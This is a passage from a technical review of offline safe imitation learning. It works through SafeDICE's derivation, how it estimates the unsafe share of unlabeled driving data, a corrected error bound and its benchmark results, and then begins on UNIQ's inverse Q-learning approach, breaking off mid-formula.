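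w(s,a) = d(s,a)/d_U(s,a).

An average over d equals an average over the unlabeled data with each sample weighted by w. For example, if the new policy would visit a state-action pair half as often as the recorded drivers did, each recorded sample of that pair has a weight of one half.

The technique goes back to *DualDICE* (Nachum, Chow and colleagues, 2019), where DICE stands for distribution correction estimation. Early uses included evaluating a new policy from old data without running it. *OptiDICE* (Lee, Jeon and colleagues, 2021) adapted the technique to find a policy, by searching for the ratio that maximizes reward while keeping the policy's behavior close to the data. SafeDICE follows OptiDICE's derivation but has no recorded reward to maximize, so it constructs one from the two datasets.

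That reward appears when the KL term is split in two. The logarithm of d/d_P equals log w minus

r_α(s,a) = log[(d_U(s,a) − α d_N(s,a)) / ((1 − α) d_U(s,a))].

Under the mixture model, r_α is the logarithm of d_P/d_U. It is positive where safe drivers go more often than the average recorded driver and negative where they go less often. Collecting the remaining terms gives

L(w,ν) = (1 − γ) E_{p_0}[ν(s)] + E_U[w(s,a)(A_ν(s,a) − log w(s,a))],

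where

A_ν(s,a) = r_α(s,a) + γ E[ν(s')] − ν(s)

and s' is the next state. Everything in L is an average over starting states or over recorded data.

Lee and colleagues interpret ν(s) as the value of being in a state and A_ν as an advantage, which is how much better an action is than the state's value suggests. In the fork example, the solution has ν = −0.81 on the left branch, 0.29 on the right branch and −0.12 at the fork, up to a constant added to all three. Neither turn has a reward of its own, but turning left has an advantage of 0.9 × (−0.81) + 0.12 = −0.61 and turning right has one of 0.38, because they lead to states with different values.

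For a fixed ν, the best w follows from ordinary calculus. The derivative of w(A − log w) is A − log w − 1, and setting it to zero gives

w(s,a) = exp(A_ν(s,a) − 1).

Since the problem is convex, the order of the maximization and the minimization does not matter. Substituting the formula for w removes the maximization altogether and leaves

minimize over ν: (1 − γ) E_{p_0}[ν(s)] + E_U[exp(A_ν(s,a) − 1)].

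This loss is convex in ν, because A_ν is linear in ν and the exponential of a linear function is convex. If ν has a separate value for each state, every local minimum of the loss is therefore a global minimum. This guarantee no longer applies when ν is a neural network, as it is in SafeDICE, because the loss is generally not convex in the network's parameters. But SafeDICE still avoids training two networks against each other, which Jang and colleagues say can make earlier DICE methods numerically unstable in offline settings.

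### A reward from an ordinary classifier

To compute r_α, the learner needs the ratio d_N/d_U, and a discriminator supplies it. SafeDICE trains a classifier c(s,a) to output 1 for labeled unsafe samples and 0 for unlabeled ones, without the correction for hidden unsafe samples that DWBC puts into its loss. The ideal output is

c* = d_N/(d_U + d_N),

and substituting it into the reward gives

r_α = log[(1 − (1 + α)c*) / ((1 − α)(1 − c*))].

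SafeDICE applies α through a formula after training the classifier, so a designer could change α without retraining. Unlike DWBC's loss, the classifier's loss can never go below zero.

At the junction the steps look like this:

| | Detour | Shared road | Hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discriminator output, c* | 0 | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| Reward, r_α | 0.51 | −0.07 | −1.53 |
| Correction ratio, w | 1.67 | 0.93 | 0.22 |
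| Resulting policy | 0.60 | 0.34 | 0.06 |

The last row is w times the frequency in the unlabeled data, and it reproduces the safe policy. The raw output of 0.52 for the shared road means that the road is slightly more common in the labeled data than in the unlabeled data, not that 52 percent of the drivers there are unsafe. After the correction, the road keeps almost all of its weight.

The reward can never exceed log(1/(1 − α)), which is 0.51 here, so an action that never appears among the labeled unsafe ones gets only a limited bonus. But the reward falls to minus infinity as c approaches 1/(1 + α), and beyond that point the logarithm is undefined. At the junction, the logarithm becomes undefined once α exceeds 0.46, the same threshold at which the losses of the earlier methods break down. SafeDICE therefore needs a good value of α as much as they do, and the claim that it needs no tuning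 depends on the rule that sets α.

### Extracting a policy

Once the learner has the weights, it trains the policy by weighted behavioral cloning on the unlabeled data:

minimize −E_U[w(s,a) log π(a|s)].

*LobsDICE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2022) presents a related method for imitating experts without records of their actions. It proves that this step exactly recovers the best policy if there are finitely many states and actions. This holds because weighting d_U by w gives the desired distribution d, and cloning d gives the policy d(s,a) divided by its sum over actions.

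In OptiDICE, Lee and colleagues report that weighted cloning works poorly in practice, because the policy learns only from samples that lie in both the data and the target distribution. Few samples do if the target is far from the data, so they train the policy on all recorded states instead.

SafeDICE is less exposed to this problem. Under the mixture model, a fraction 1 − α of the unlabeled data is safe, so d_P/d_U can never exceed 1/(1 − α). With α = 0.4, the correct weight is never above 1.67. In methods that imitate labeled experts, by contrast, the expert may visit states that are missing from the unlabeled data. *LobsDICE* assumes that this does not happen, while *Revisiting Distribution Correction Estimation for Offline Imitation Learning with Suboptimal Dataset* removes that assumption and also changes how the policy is extracted. SafeDICE may still do badly when α is large, because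 there is little safe data to clone, and in states that only unsafe drivers visit. Those states get weights near zero, so the policy gets almost no training in how to get out of one if the car enters it by mistake.

### The algorithm in practice

The learner uses three networks: the discriminator, the network for ν and the policy. In words, the procedure is:

1. Train the discriminator to separate the labeled unsafe samples from the unlabeled ones.
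2. Set α from the discriminator's outputs on the unlabeled data, and compute the reward r_α.
3. Take a batch of unlabeled steps and adjust ν to lower the convex loss.
4. Compute the weights from the current ν and adjust the policy by weighted cloning.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4.

The policy does not appear in the losses for the discriminator or for ν, so a poor policy early in training cannot distort the training of either, as it can with the discriminator in DWBC. Jang and colleagues ran 1.2 million iterations on the Real-World RL tasks and 1 million on Safety Gym, with γ = 0.99 and batches of 512 samples.

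They also replaced the loss for ν with a more stable one, following Kim, Seo and colleagues, in *DemoDICE*, whose code they built on. The trouble with the original is its exponential. If one sample has an advantage of 20, the loss contains e^19, or about 180 million, and a single update can wreck the network. The version used in practice is

minimize over ν: (1 − γ) E_{p_0}[ν(s)] + log E_U[exp(A_ν(s,a))].

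The gradient of the second term is a weighted average over the samples, with weights that sum to 1. An extreme sample may still dominate the average, but it no longer makes the update enormous. *Versatile Offline Imitation from Observations and Examples via Regularized State-Occupancy Matching* (Ma, Shen and colleagues, 2022) reaches the same logarithmic form in a related method by requiring from the start that d be a probability distribution.

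The *LobsDICE* paper proves, for a loss of the same form, that both versions have the same minimum value. In the logarithmic version, adding a constant C to every ν raises the first term by (1 − γ)C and lowers the second by the same amount, so the loss determines ν only up to an additive constant. The weights exp(A_ν) are therefore correct only up to a common factor, which cancels when Jang and colleagues divide by the sum of the weights in the cloning step.

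Another approximation matters more for safety. A_ν includes the average of ν over all possible next states, but a recording shows only the one that followed. Lee and colleagues use that one state in place of the average and note that this biases the loss unless the environment is deterministic. Suppose an action leads with equal probability to a state where γν is 1 or to one where it is −1. The average is 0, which gives a factor of exp(0) = 1. Averaging the exponentials instead gives (e + 1/e)/2 ≈ 1.54, so this action gets 54 percent more weight than one that reliably leads to the average outcome. A learner that uses SafeDICE in this way would tend to favor risky actions, which could matter on real roads, where other drivers make the next state uncertain. Kim, Seo and colleagues (2025) point out in *Semi-gradient DICE for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that a separate network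 can learn the average first and remove this bias.

### Results on five tasks

Jang and colleagues made their own demonstrations because no standard dataset existed. For the Real-World RL tasks, they trained policies using the same reinforcement learning algorithm with and without a cost penalty in the reward. For Safety Gym, they used PPO, a common algorithm that ignored the cost, and PPO-Lagrangian, a variant that constrains it. Cartpole has 5,000 unlabeled trajectories and 80 labeled unsafe ones. The other four tasks each have 2,000 unlabeled trajectories, plus 10 labeled unsafe ones for Walker and 50 each for Quadruped, Goal and Button. In every task except Button, the safe and unsafe demonstrations have almost the same return, so a learner can avoid the unsafe behavior without doing worse at the task.

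The text and data table in SafeDICE disagree about the Safety Gym data. According to the text, the labeled unsafe demonstrations came from PPO-Lagrangian, the policy trained to respect the constraint. But in the table these demonstrations have by far the higher mean costs, which would fit a policy trained without the constraint. The text is probably wrong, because SafeDICE had a lower cost than plain cloning in both tasks. If the low-cost trajectories had been labeled unsafe, a working method would have avoided them and ended up with a higher cost than cloning.

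The table below gives the mean cost over 500 test trajectories per policy, averaged over five runs. COptiDICE, the constrained-RL reference, received the true reward and cost of every step. The last column shows what percentage of the cost gap SafeDICE closes between plain cloning and the safe demonstrations. On Walker, for example, this is (152.25 − 68.90)/(152.25 − 56.14) = 87 percent.

| Task | Safe demonstrations | Cloning | DWBC | SafeDICE | COptiDICE | Gap closed by SafeDICE |
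|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | 72 | 184 | 190 | 155 | 98 | 26% |
| Walker | 56 | 152 | 106 | 69 | 78 | 87% |
| Quadruped | 97 | 178 | 167 | 148 | 130 | 37% |
| Goal | 14 | 51 | 48 | 39 | 49 | 32% |
| Button | 12 | 98 | 96 | 71 | 111 | 32% |

SafeDICE has a lower mean cost than cloning and all three adapted baselines in every task, and the differences are large compared with the standard errors. In Goal, for example, its mean cost is 39.5 (standard error 0.9), while DWBC's is 48.0 (standard error 1.8). Even with its best setting, DWBC closes 49 percent of the gap on Walker and at most 14 percent on the other tasks.

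SafeDICE improves less outside Walker, leaving about two thirds of the gap or more on the other four tasks. Its cost in Button is still nearly six times that of the safe demonstrations. The share of test runs that exceed the cost limit is 21 percent in Goal, 24 percent in Quadruped, 30 percent in Button and 34 percent in Cartpole. The paper's abstract describes the learned policy as satisfying the cost constraint, but by this measure that is true only in Walker, where the share rounds to zero.

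This shortfall does not follow from the derivation, because with exact estimates the method would recover the safe policy. It could come from a wrong α, a poor discriminator, errors in ν or the usual compounding errors of cloning. The published comparison does not include a policy cloned from the safe trajectories alone. Such a policy would have helped to separate these causes, since it makes cloning errors but needs no α, discriminator or ν.

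Walker's data may be easier to separate. The worst tenth of the cloned policy's runs accounts for 35 percent of its total cost in Walker, compared with 18 to 22 percent in the other tasks. This suggests that the clone usually walks safely but sometimes falls into a distinctly unsafe gait. Making that gait less likely could then remove most of the cost. This would also explain why ten labels were enough. The average cost of the worst tenth of runs (CVaR 10%) falls from 531 to 125, which is below the clone's average over all runs.

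In Cartpole, by contrast, the worst runs did not improve. The CVaR 10% cost is 404 for SafeDICE and 393 for cloning. Jang and colleagues explain that the cart sometimes starts where a violation is unavoidable. That may be true of some violations, but it cannot account for most of the cost. COptiDICE has a CVaR 10% cost of 184 and exceeds the limit in only 6 percent of runs, so a much safer policy than the one SafeDICE found was evidently possible.

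The return stays close to that of plain cloning in four tasks. In Button, normalized return falls from 89 to 71, mostly because the safe demonstrations have a 62 percent lower return than the unsafe ones. The careful policy in Button presses fewer buttons, and a learner without rewards gets no signal that it should press more. Users who want both safety and performance would need safe demonstrations that also perform well, or more information about the task.

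*COptiDICE* (2022) uses the same correction ratio but looks for the stationary distribution with the highest reward among those whose cost stays within a limit. Its mean cost is lower than SafeDICE's in Cartpole and Quadruped and higher in Walker, Goal and Button. Jang and colleagues reasonably conclude that SafeDICE is competitive with it despite using far less annotation.

However, the result is partly due to weaknesses in COptiDICE, which had the highest return in Button but also the highest cost. In their 2025 analysis of DICE methods, Kim and colleagues note that earlier methods mostly handled small finite problems or had trouble competing in continuous ones. The safe demonstrations are a better comparison than COptiDICE because they show a cost that some policy reached.

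### Fewer labels, other mixtures and no flow constraint

Jang and colleagues ran their remaining tests on Walker, the task where SafeDICE does best, and reported the results as learning curves without exact figures. SafeDICE's lead over the other methods grew as the number of labeled trajectories fell from 50 to 5. DWBC depended little on the number of labels but had a higher cost than SafeDICE throughout. The ranking method came close to SafeDICE when labels were plentiful, so SafeDICE seems to help mainly when the labeled set is small.

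SafeDICE also varied the composition of the unlabeled data. Two mixtures combined 250 or 500 safe trajectories with 1,000 unsafe ones, and two combined 1,000 safe trajectories with 500 or 250 unsafe ones, giving unsafe shares of 0.80, 0.67, 0.33 and 0.20. The method outperformed the baselines on all four. This result is useful because a method with a fixed setting would probably suit only some mixtures. However, the experiment did not include data in which unsafe behavior is very rare or nearly universal, and every mixture came from two distinct policies.

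In a further test, removing the labeled unsafe demonstrations made safety worse, as expected, because the learner then had no information for distinguishing safe from unsafe behavior. Removing the flow constraint also made the results worse. Without the constraint, ν disappears and the cloning weights are proportional to exp(r_α), which are the weights DWBC would ideally use with η = α. The drop in performance therefore suggests that the constraint corrects real errors in the discriminator, much as it does at the fork.

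Research on reward-based methods complicates this conclusion. Kim and colleagues (2025) studied variants of OptiDICE that ignore part of the gradient when updating ν. These variants no longer satisfy the flow constraint, but they outperform the original in large continuous tasks. Their weights give sensible action probabilities within each state, but not how often the policy will reach that state. Cloning still works because it needs only the action probabilities, but a method that uses the weights to estimate total cost exceeds its cost limit.

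SafeDICE never estimates a cost, so it might still work with the same shortcut. The shortcut is also milder than the change Jang and colleagues tested, because the variants still pass information back from later states to earlier decisions. SafeDICE may benefit more from this look-ahead than from exact agreement between inflow and visits. The Walker test removed both together, so its results cannot separate their effects.

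## Estimating how much of the unlabeled data is unsafe

With unlimited data, SafeDICE aims at the same kind of distribution as DWBC and the method that subtracts the unsafe likelihood during training. All three subtract a multiple k of the unsafe frequencies from the unlabeled ones and rescale the remainder:

(d_U − k d_N)/(1 − k).

The multiple is η in DWBC, κ in the likelihood method and α in SafeDICE. The Bellman flow constraint in SafeDICE makes no difference here, because d_U and d_N both satisfy it and their weights in this formula, 1/(1 − k) and −k/(1 − k), add up to 1, so the combination satisfies it too. The combination is a valid stationary distribution as long as none of its entries is negative.

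In practice, the methods behave differently on finite data and set k differently. The designer chooses k in DWBC and the likelihood method, while SafeDICE computes it from the two datasets.

Errors in k matter more in one direction than in the other. Substituting the mixture model for d_U turns the target into

((1 − α) d_P + (α − k) d_N)/(1 − k).

If k is too small, a fraction (α − k)/(1 − k) of the imitated behavior is still unsafe. With α = 0.4 and k = 0.2, this fraction is one quarter. If k is too large, the learner also removes some of what safe drivers do, mainly the actions they share with unsafe drivers.

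If C_U and C_N are the mean costs of the unlabeled and unsafe data, the target's mean cost is (C_U − k C_N)/(1 − k). Its slope in k is (C_U − C_N)/(1 − k)², so the cost falls as k grows whenever the unsafe data has a higher mean cost than the unlabeled data. Under the mixture model, only an underestimate of α therefore makes the target less safe than the safe demonstrators, though an overestimate can hurt task performance.

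### Why the data do not determine α

An unsafe share of 0.4 and a safe policy that takes the hazard 6 percent of the time would produce the frequencies observed at the junction. So would an unsafe share of 0.2 and a safe policy that takes the hazard 19.5 percent of the time, or an unsafe share of zero and a safe policy that takes it 27.6 percent of the time. More recordings would not help to choose among these explanations.

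Statisticians call this problem mixture proportion estimation. Garg, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Mixture Proportion Estimation and PU Learning*, give a short proof that it has no unique answer. If a share α fits the data, so does any smaller share α − δ, because the leftover unsafe behavior can go into a new "safe" distribution

d_P' = ((1 − α) d_P + δ d_N)/(1 − α + δ).

The data do set an upper limit. The largest share that fits is the smallest value of d_U/d_N, which is 0.46 at the junction.

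Choosing one answer requires an assumption about the safe drivers. The standard assumption is irreducibility, which Blanchard, Lee and Scott introduced in 2010. It requires that the safe distribution not be a mixture that contains the unsafe one. In practice, some behavior must be common enough among unsafe drivers to show up and almost absent among safe ones. The true share is then the largest share that fits the data. *Estimating the class prior and posterior from noisy positives and unlabeled data*, a 2016 paper, describes this choice as preferring the answer that makes the two groups as different as possible.

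Irreducibility can hold even if safe drivers sometimes take every action that unsafe drivers take. *Class Proportion Estimation with Application to Multiclass Anomaly Rejection* (2013) gives the example of two bell curves with different centers, where the labeled group's curve is at least as wide as the other. Suppose safe drivers steer around +1 and unsafe drivers around −1, both with a standard deviation of 1, and α = 0.4. Half of the unsafe actions but only 2.3 percent of the safe ones are below −1. Dividing the fraction of unlabeled actions in that range by the fraction of unsafe actions there gives an estimate of 0.427. Using only actions below −3 gives 0.401, but just 2.3 percent of unsafe actions are in that range, so a small labeled set may contain none.

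The assumption fails if unsafe drivers' steering varies less than safe drivers' steering. When the safe drivers' standard deviation is 2 instead of 1, safe steering is at least 0.26 times as common as unsafe steering at every angle. The largest unsafe share that fits the data is then 0.55, no matter how much data the learner has.

Yao, Liu and colleagues (2020) point out in *Towards Mixture Proportion Estimation without Irreducibility* that the assumption is hard to check because nobody has samples from the unobserved group, here labeled safe drivers. Jang and colleagues argue that safe and unsafe policies behave differently, so unsafe policies must often do something that safe ones rarely do. That is plausible, but a violation alone may not qualify. In their Goal task, judging by the mean costs, safe demonstrators make unsafe contacts at about 13 percent of the unsafe rate. The assumption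 would require some narrower behavior, such as driving straight through the middle of a hazard zone.

### How SafeDICE sets α

SafeDICE uses the largest share that fits:

α̂ = min d_U/d_N = α + (1 − α)m, where m = min d_P/d_N.

Dividing the mixture equation by d_N and taking the minimum gives the second form. The number m measures how far irreducibility fails. The estimate is exact when m is zero and otherwise too high by (1 − α)m. Yao and colleagues derive the same expression for the error of standard estimators in general.

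At the junction, safe drivers take the hazard a tenth as often as unsafe drivers do, so m = 0.06/0.60 = 0.1 and α̂ = 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.46. The estimated safe policy is therefore (0.667, 0.333, 0), the same policy that DWBC reaches with η = 0.46. The true safe policy is (0.60, 0.34, 0.06).

The estimate is wrong, but the error is mostly harmless for this purpose. The estimate removes the hazard completely, although even careful drivers sometimes go through it. The error would do more harm if the rare risky action were sometimes necessary, such as crossing a solid line to get around a crashed car.

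Yao and colleagues propose reducing the bias by finding the behavior that is rarest in the unobserved group relative to the labeled group and counting all of it as belonging to the labeled group. At the junction, this means treating every trip through the hazard as unsafe, including those by careful drivers. The share becomes 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.06 = 0.436, which is closer to 0.4 than 0.46 is. Subtracting the regrouped trips leaves (0.638, 0.362, 0), the distribution of careful drivers' trips that avoid the hazard. A designer might well prefer that policy to one that copies the careful drivers exactly.

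*Cost-Sensitive Unbiased Risk Estimation for Multi-Class Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2025) describes another way to correct overestimates, in which du Plessis and colleagues fit the mixture with a penalty that rules out impossible combinations. At the junction, though, a better fit cannot help choose between 0.4 and 0.46, because both values fit the data perfectly.

Mislabeled trajectories can make the estimated unsafe share wrong without affecting the resulting policy. Suppose a tenth of the labeled trajectories are in fact safe, α is 0.4 and irreducibility holds. For behavior that only unsafe drivers show, the labeled frequency is 0.9 times d_N, so the minimum ratio is 0.4/0.9 = 0.444 instead of 0.4. Subtracting 0.444 times the labeled data removes all of the unsafe behavior and the same small fraction of all safe behavior. Rescaling restores that fraction, so the resulting policy is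 exactly right.

### Correcting the published error bound

Jang and colleagues give a guarantee for their choice of α. If m is at most ε, the total variation distance between the true and estimated safe distributions is at most ε/(1 + ε). This distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions, which equals the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any event.

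The proof contains a sign error. From the formula for α̂,

1 − α̂ = 1 − α − (1 − α)m = (1 − α)(1 − m),

but the proof puts a plus sign in front of the last term and ends up dividing by 1 + m. With that denominator, the estimated probabilities add up to (1 − m)/(1 + m) instead of 1. The mistake also shows in a later step, where the true distribution exceeds the estimate for every state-action pair. Two distributions that both add up to 1 can't differ that way.

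With the correct sign, the estimate is

d̂_P = (d_P − m d_N)/(1 − m),

and subtracting d_P gives m(d_P − d_N)/(1 − m). The error is therefore exactly

m/(1 − m) × the total variation distance between d_P and d_N.

Because d_P is never less than m d_N, that distance is at most 1 − m, so the error is at most m. At the junction, the distance between the safe and unsafe policies is 0.6, which gives an error of 0.1/0.9 × 0.6 = 0.067.

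A two-action example violates the published bound. Let d_P = (0.1, 0.9) and d_N = (1, 0). Then m = 0.1, the estimate is (0, 1) and the error is 0.1, but the published bound is 0.1/1.1 ≈ 0.091. The gap widens as m grows. With d_P = (0.5, 0.5) and the same d_N, m is 0.5, the error is 0.5 and the published bound is about 0.33.

The correction doesn't change the method, and the main conclusion still holds because the error goes to zero as m does. But both bounds assume that the ratios are exact and that the labeled data represent the unsafe behavior in the unlabeled set, and neither assumption is guaranteed in practice.

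### When the labels cover the wrong mix of violations

Suppose unsafe drivers either run red lights or tailgate, and safe drivers do neither. With α = 0.4, the unlabeled data consist of 20 percent red-light running, 20 percent tailgating and 60 percent safe driving. The labels come mostly from red-light cameras, so 80 percent of the labeled behavior is red-light running and 20 percent is tailgating.

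| | Red light | Tailgating | Safe driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlabeled data | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Labeled unsafe data | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Ratio | 0.25 | 1 | infinite |
| Estimated safe distribution | 0 | 0.20 | 0.80 |

The minimum ratio is 0.25, so SafeDICE underestimates the unsafe share. Subtracting 0.25 times the labeled data removes all of the red-light running but only a quarter of the tailgating. After rescaling, the remaining tailgating makes up a fifth of the estimated safe distribution. Irreducibility holds here, so the mismatch causes all of the error.

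Plain cloning also tailgates 20 percent of the time, so SafeDICE does not reduce tailgating in this example. If the labels contained no tailgating, α̂ would be 0.2 and the learned policy would tailgate 25 percent of the time, more than the clone, because removing one violation makes everything else more common. Knowing the true α would not help much either. Subtracting 0.4 times the labeled data makes the red-light entry negative, and setting that entry to zero still leaves the policy tailgating 17 percent of the time.

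Jang and colleagues tested this kind of mismatch in a small grid world. The unsafe demonstrations came from two policies, mixed in different proportions in the labeled and unlabeled sets. They report that SafeDICE avoided the unsafe behavior completely, while the baselines either followed some of it or did not fully recover the safe behavior.

The calculation above suggests that exact subtraction should leave a residue that the flow constraint can't remove. The labeled data are a mixture of valid stationary distributions, so the faulty target satisfies the constraint. One possible explanation is that the mismatch was mild. If the labeled split were 55/45 and the unlabeled split 50/50, only about 6 percent of the estimated distribution would be unsafe. The results appear as a picture, with fainter arrows for less likely actions, and the text gives neither the proportions nor the remaining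 probabilities. A small residue would be easy to miss in the picture, so the test is weak evidence that SafeDICE can cope with a serious mismatch.

The reverse mismatch is less harmful. Crash recorders may capture extreme maneuvers that never occur in the unlabeled data. For these maneuvers, the ratio d_U/d_N is zero, so the minimum over all state-action pairs would also be zero and nothing would be subtracted. The published algorithm avoids this by taking the minimum only over unlabeled samples.

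In a larger comparison, Seo and colleagues found that SafeDICE exceeded the cost limit on 20 of 38 tasks. They attribute this to unsafe demonstrations that covered too little of the possible unsafe behavior, so the policy could still act unsafely in ways the demonstrations did not show. A high share of unsafe trajectories in the unlabeled data may also have contributed. Their results table lists SafeDICE's inputs as unsafe demonstrations and high-return demonstrations. If the high-return demonstrations served as its unlabeled data, that data came from pools in which unsafe trajectories outnumber safe ones in 36 of the 38 tasks and make up 97 percent in one navigation task.

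Some statistical models allow labeled and unlabeled positive examples to follow different distributions. According to *Modeling positive and unlabeled data with a generalized additive density ratio model* (2025), earlier work on such models assumed a specific, linear form for the density ratios. The paper's model allows more flexible forms but still requires some assumed structure.

### From exact ratios to discriminator outputs

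SafeDICE computes the unknown ratio d_U/d_N from the discriminator's output c, since 1/c − 1 equals the ratio when the discriminator is ideal. It then takes the smallest value of 1/c − 1 over all unlabeled samples and subtracts 0.00001 to keep the logarithm in the reward finite.

Because α̂ is a minimum over the unlabeled samples, one overconfident discriminator output can undo most of the method's benefit, even if all the others are accurate. The published experiments do not isolate this weakness. If the discriminator outputs 0.99 for just one unlabeled sample, α̂ is at most 0.01. At the junction, subtracting such a small multiple would leave the policy going through the hazard 27.3 percent of the time, almost as often as the plain clone.

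More unlabeled data could make this worse. Suppose the estimates of log(d_U/d_N) for trips through the hazard have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.5. The smallest estimated ratio would typically be about 0.09 among 1,000 trips and about 0.04 among a million, when the correct value is 0.46. A real network makes similar errors on similar inputs, so the drop would probably be smaller. SafeDICE's discriminator also has the same gradient penalty as DWBC's, which should help limit the drop.

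This error lowers α̂, while a failure of irreducibility raises it. Underestimating α is the dangerous error because it leaves unsafe behavior in the target.

Memorization can also raise the estimate. Garg and colleagues note that large networks memorize the hidden positive examples in unlabeled data and confidently assign them to the wrong class. In SafeDICE, the discriminator would then give hidden unsafe samples low outputs, which would raise their ratios. This can happen because SafeDICE computes the minimum on the same unlabeled data that trained the discriminator.

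Garg and colleagues designed an estimator that avoids both problems by using held-out data and comparing groups of samples instead of single ones. For each threshold z, it computes the fraction of unlabeled samples with a score above z and divides it by the fraction of labeled samples above z. It then picks the threshold with the lowest upper confidence bound on this ratio, which stops it from choosing a tiny group with a low ratio by chance. If some high-scoring group contains only positive examples, the estimate converges to the true share. The method is still in use, for example in *Positive-Unlabeled Preference Optimization For Chest X-ray Report Generation* (2026).

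In tests with a true share of 0.5, the basic estimator was off by 0.011 on film reviews, 0.091 on a set of small photographs and 0.176 on photographs of cats and dogs. A fuller version, which alternates between estimating the share and retraining the classifier without the unlabeled samples that look most positive, cut these errors to 0.008, 0.026 and 0.078. Garg and colleagues also mention an earlier estimator based on classifier outputs, whose author reported that it often returned zero.

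Such an estimator would still be imprecise with the small labeled sets common in safe imitation learning. Suppose there are 2,000 unlabeled trajectories and each trajectory contributes one decision at the junction. With 10 labeled trajectories, as in Walker, the estimate of 0.46 would typically be off by about 0.12. With 50, it would be off by about 0.06. The formal guarantee from Garg and colleagues is much looser, at ±0.38 for 10 labeled trajectories and ±0.20 for 50, with 90 percent confidence.

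The plain minimum has the practical advantage of keeping the logarithm in SafeDICE's reward defined for every unlabeled sample. A more robust estimate would usually be higher than the smallest individual ratio, so some samples would need clipping.

In DexDICE, Seo and colleagues avoid estimating the share, which they call "notoriously hard to identify". They rely only on the order of the discriminator's estimated ratios, which does not depend on the share. But they still need a cutoff, and they set it using labeled safe demonstrations, which are not available in the original problem.

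### Tests with fixed values

Jang and colleagues compared the automatic estimate with nine fixed values of α, from 0 to 0.8, in Walker. They clipped the reward wherever a fixed value made the logarithm undefined. Performance varied with α, as it did with η in DWBC, and the automatic estimate gave the best results.

This supports the estimator in Walker. Setting α to zero makes the unlabeled data the target, so if α̂ had collapsed to zero, the automatic version would have done no better than that setting. The comparison is weaker evidence that the estimate is accurate, because the only fixed values near the middle were 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. If the true share were 0.5, choosing 0.4 would leave 17 percent of the target unsafe and, if irreducibility held, 0.6 would be too high for the formula to work without clipping.

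The mean costs from the main experiments allow a rough check on the other tasks. If cloning reproduces the unlabeled data, its cost indicates what share of the behavior is unsafe. Setting (C_U − k C_N)/(1 − k) equal to the cost of SafeDICE's policy and solving for k then gives the multiple of d_N that the method effectively removed.

| Task | Unsafe share implied by cloning | Multiple effectively removed by SafeDICE |
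|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | 0.46 | 0.18 |
| Walker | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| Quadruped | 0.36 | 0.17 |
| Goal | 0.40 | 0.17 |
| Button | 0.56 | 0.29 |

SafeDICE removed nearly all of what it should have in Walker, but only about half in the other four tasks. This pattern could result from an α̂ that is too low, a discriminator that confuses safe and unsafe actions, or a policy that drifts away from the behavior it imitates. Jang and colleagues built the datasets, so they could have compared α̂ with the true unsafe share in each task, but they published only returns and costs.

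## UNIQ, 2024: moving away from the unsafe demonstrations

SafeDICE subtracts the unsafe behavior from the unlabeled data and imitates what remains. In the UNIQ paper, Hoang and colleagues object that the remainder may not be worth imitating. For example, some of the unreviewed drives may come from beginners who stall at every light. Stalling breaks no rules, so the subtraction leaves these drives in, and the policy learns to stall. This can't happen under the two-policy mixture model, where the remainder is exactly the safe policy. But real recordings may include other kinds of poor behavior, and Hoang and colleagues allow for random behavior in the unlabeled data.

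UNIQ therefore has no distribution to imitate, and instead looks for a policy whose stationary distribution is as far as possible from the unsafe one. This means it doesn't require the unsafe share α. Jang and colleagues had rejected a version of this idea because the KL divergence has no upper bound, so UNIQ needs a different measure of distance. Hoang, Mai and Varakantham later presented the same approach at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, in *No Experts, No Problem* (2025). The experimental figures below come from the 2024 paper.

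### Inverse Q-learning

Inverse reinforcement learning starts with recorded behavior and looks for a reward that would explain it. For imitation, the learner searches for a reward that scores the expert far above any other policy, while the policy tries to catch up. Training a reward and a policy against each other is often unstable. Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021), in *IQ-Learn*, avoid this by learning a single function Q(s,a), which estimates the total future reward after taking action a in state s, plus a bonus for keeping later choices random. The policy is the softmax of Q,

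π(a|s) = exp Q(s,a) / Σ_{a'} exp Q(s,a'),

and the reward is what remains of Q after subtracting the discounted value of the next state:

r(s,a) = Q(s,a) − γ E[V(s')], where V(s) = log Σ_a exp Q(s,a).

Every reward function corresponds to exactly one such Q, so searching over Q excludes no reward function. The learner maximizes the resulting objective, which is concave in Q. This protects against poor local solutions, as the convexity of SafeDICE's loss does.

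### Reversing the objective

UNIQ replaces the expert data with unsafe data and reverses the search for a reward:

minimize over π and r: E_N[r] − E_π[r] − H(π) + ψ(r).

H(π) is the policy's entropy, which measures how random its choices are, and ψ(r) is a penalty on large rewards. The reward should be low for unsafe behavior and high for the policy's own behavior, and the policy should collect as much reward as possible. Hoang and colleagues call the training cooperative because the reward and the policy are both chosen to minimize the same quantity.

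To see what this achieves, fix the policy and find the best reward. The terms that contain r are

−[Σ r(s,a)(d_π(s,a) − d_N(s,a)) − ψ(r)].

The largest value the bracket can reach is called the convex conjugate of ψ, written ψ*(d_π − d_N). The whole problem is therefore equivalent to

maximize over π: ψ*(d_π − d_N) + H(π).

The published proposition has a minus sign before the entropy, but the sign changes to a plus partway through the proof. The plus sign is consistent with the original objective and the softmax policy.

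The function ψ* serves as the distance, and the penalty ψ determines its form. Without a penalty, the learner could multiply any difference between the two distributions by an unlimited reward, and the distance would be infinite. UNIQ's training loss averages the penalty over the unlabeled data. If the penalty is r²/2, the best reward is

r = (d_π − d_N)/d_U,

and the distance is

½ Σ (d_π − d_N)²/d_U.

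This distance is finite as long as the policy sticks to behavior that occurs in the unlabeled data. IQ-Learn averages the penalty over the demonstrations being imitated. Doing the same with the unsafe demonstrations would put d_N in the denominator and again make the distance infinite for any policy that takes the detour at the junction.

The UNIQ paper gives the penalty as t − t², which is concave. This is probably another sign error, because adding it to a loss that the learner minimizes would leave the loss with no lower bound. The follow-up paper *Learning What to Do and What Not To Do* (Hoang, Mai and colleagues, 2025), whose method also learns from expert demonstrations, uses t²/2, as do the examples below.

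For any fixed reward, the best policy is the softmax of the corresponding Q. Substituting it leaves a loss in Q alone:

F(Q) = E_N[r_Q] − (1 − γ) E_{p_0}[V(s)] + ψ(r_Q),

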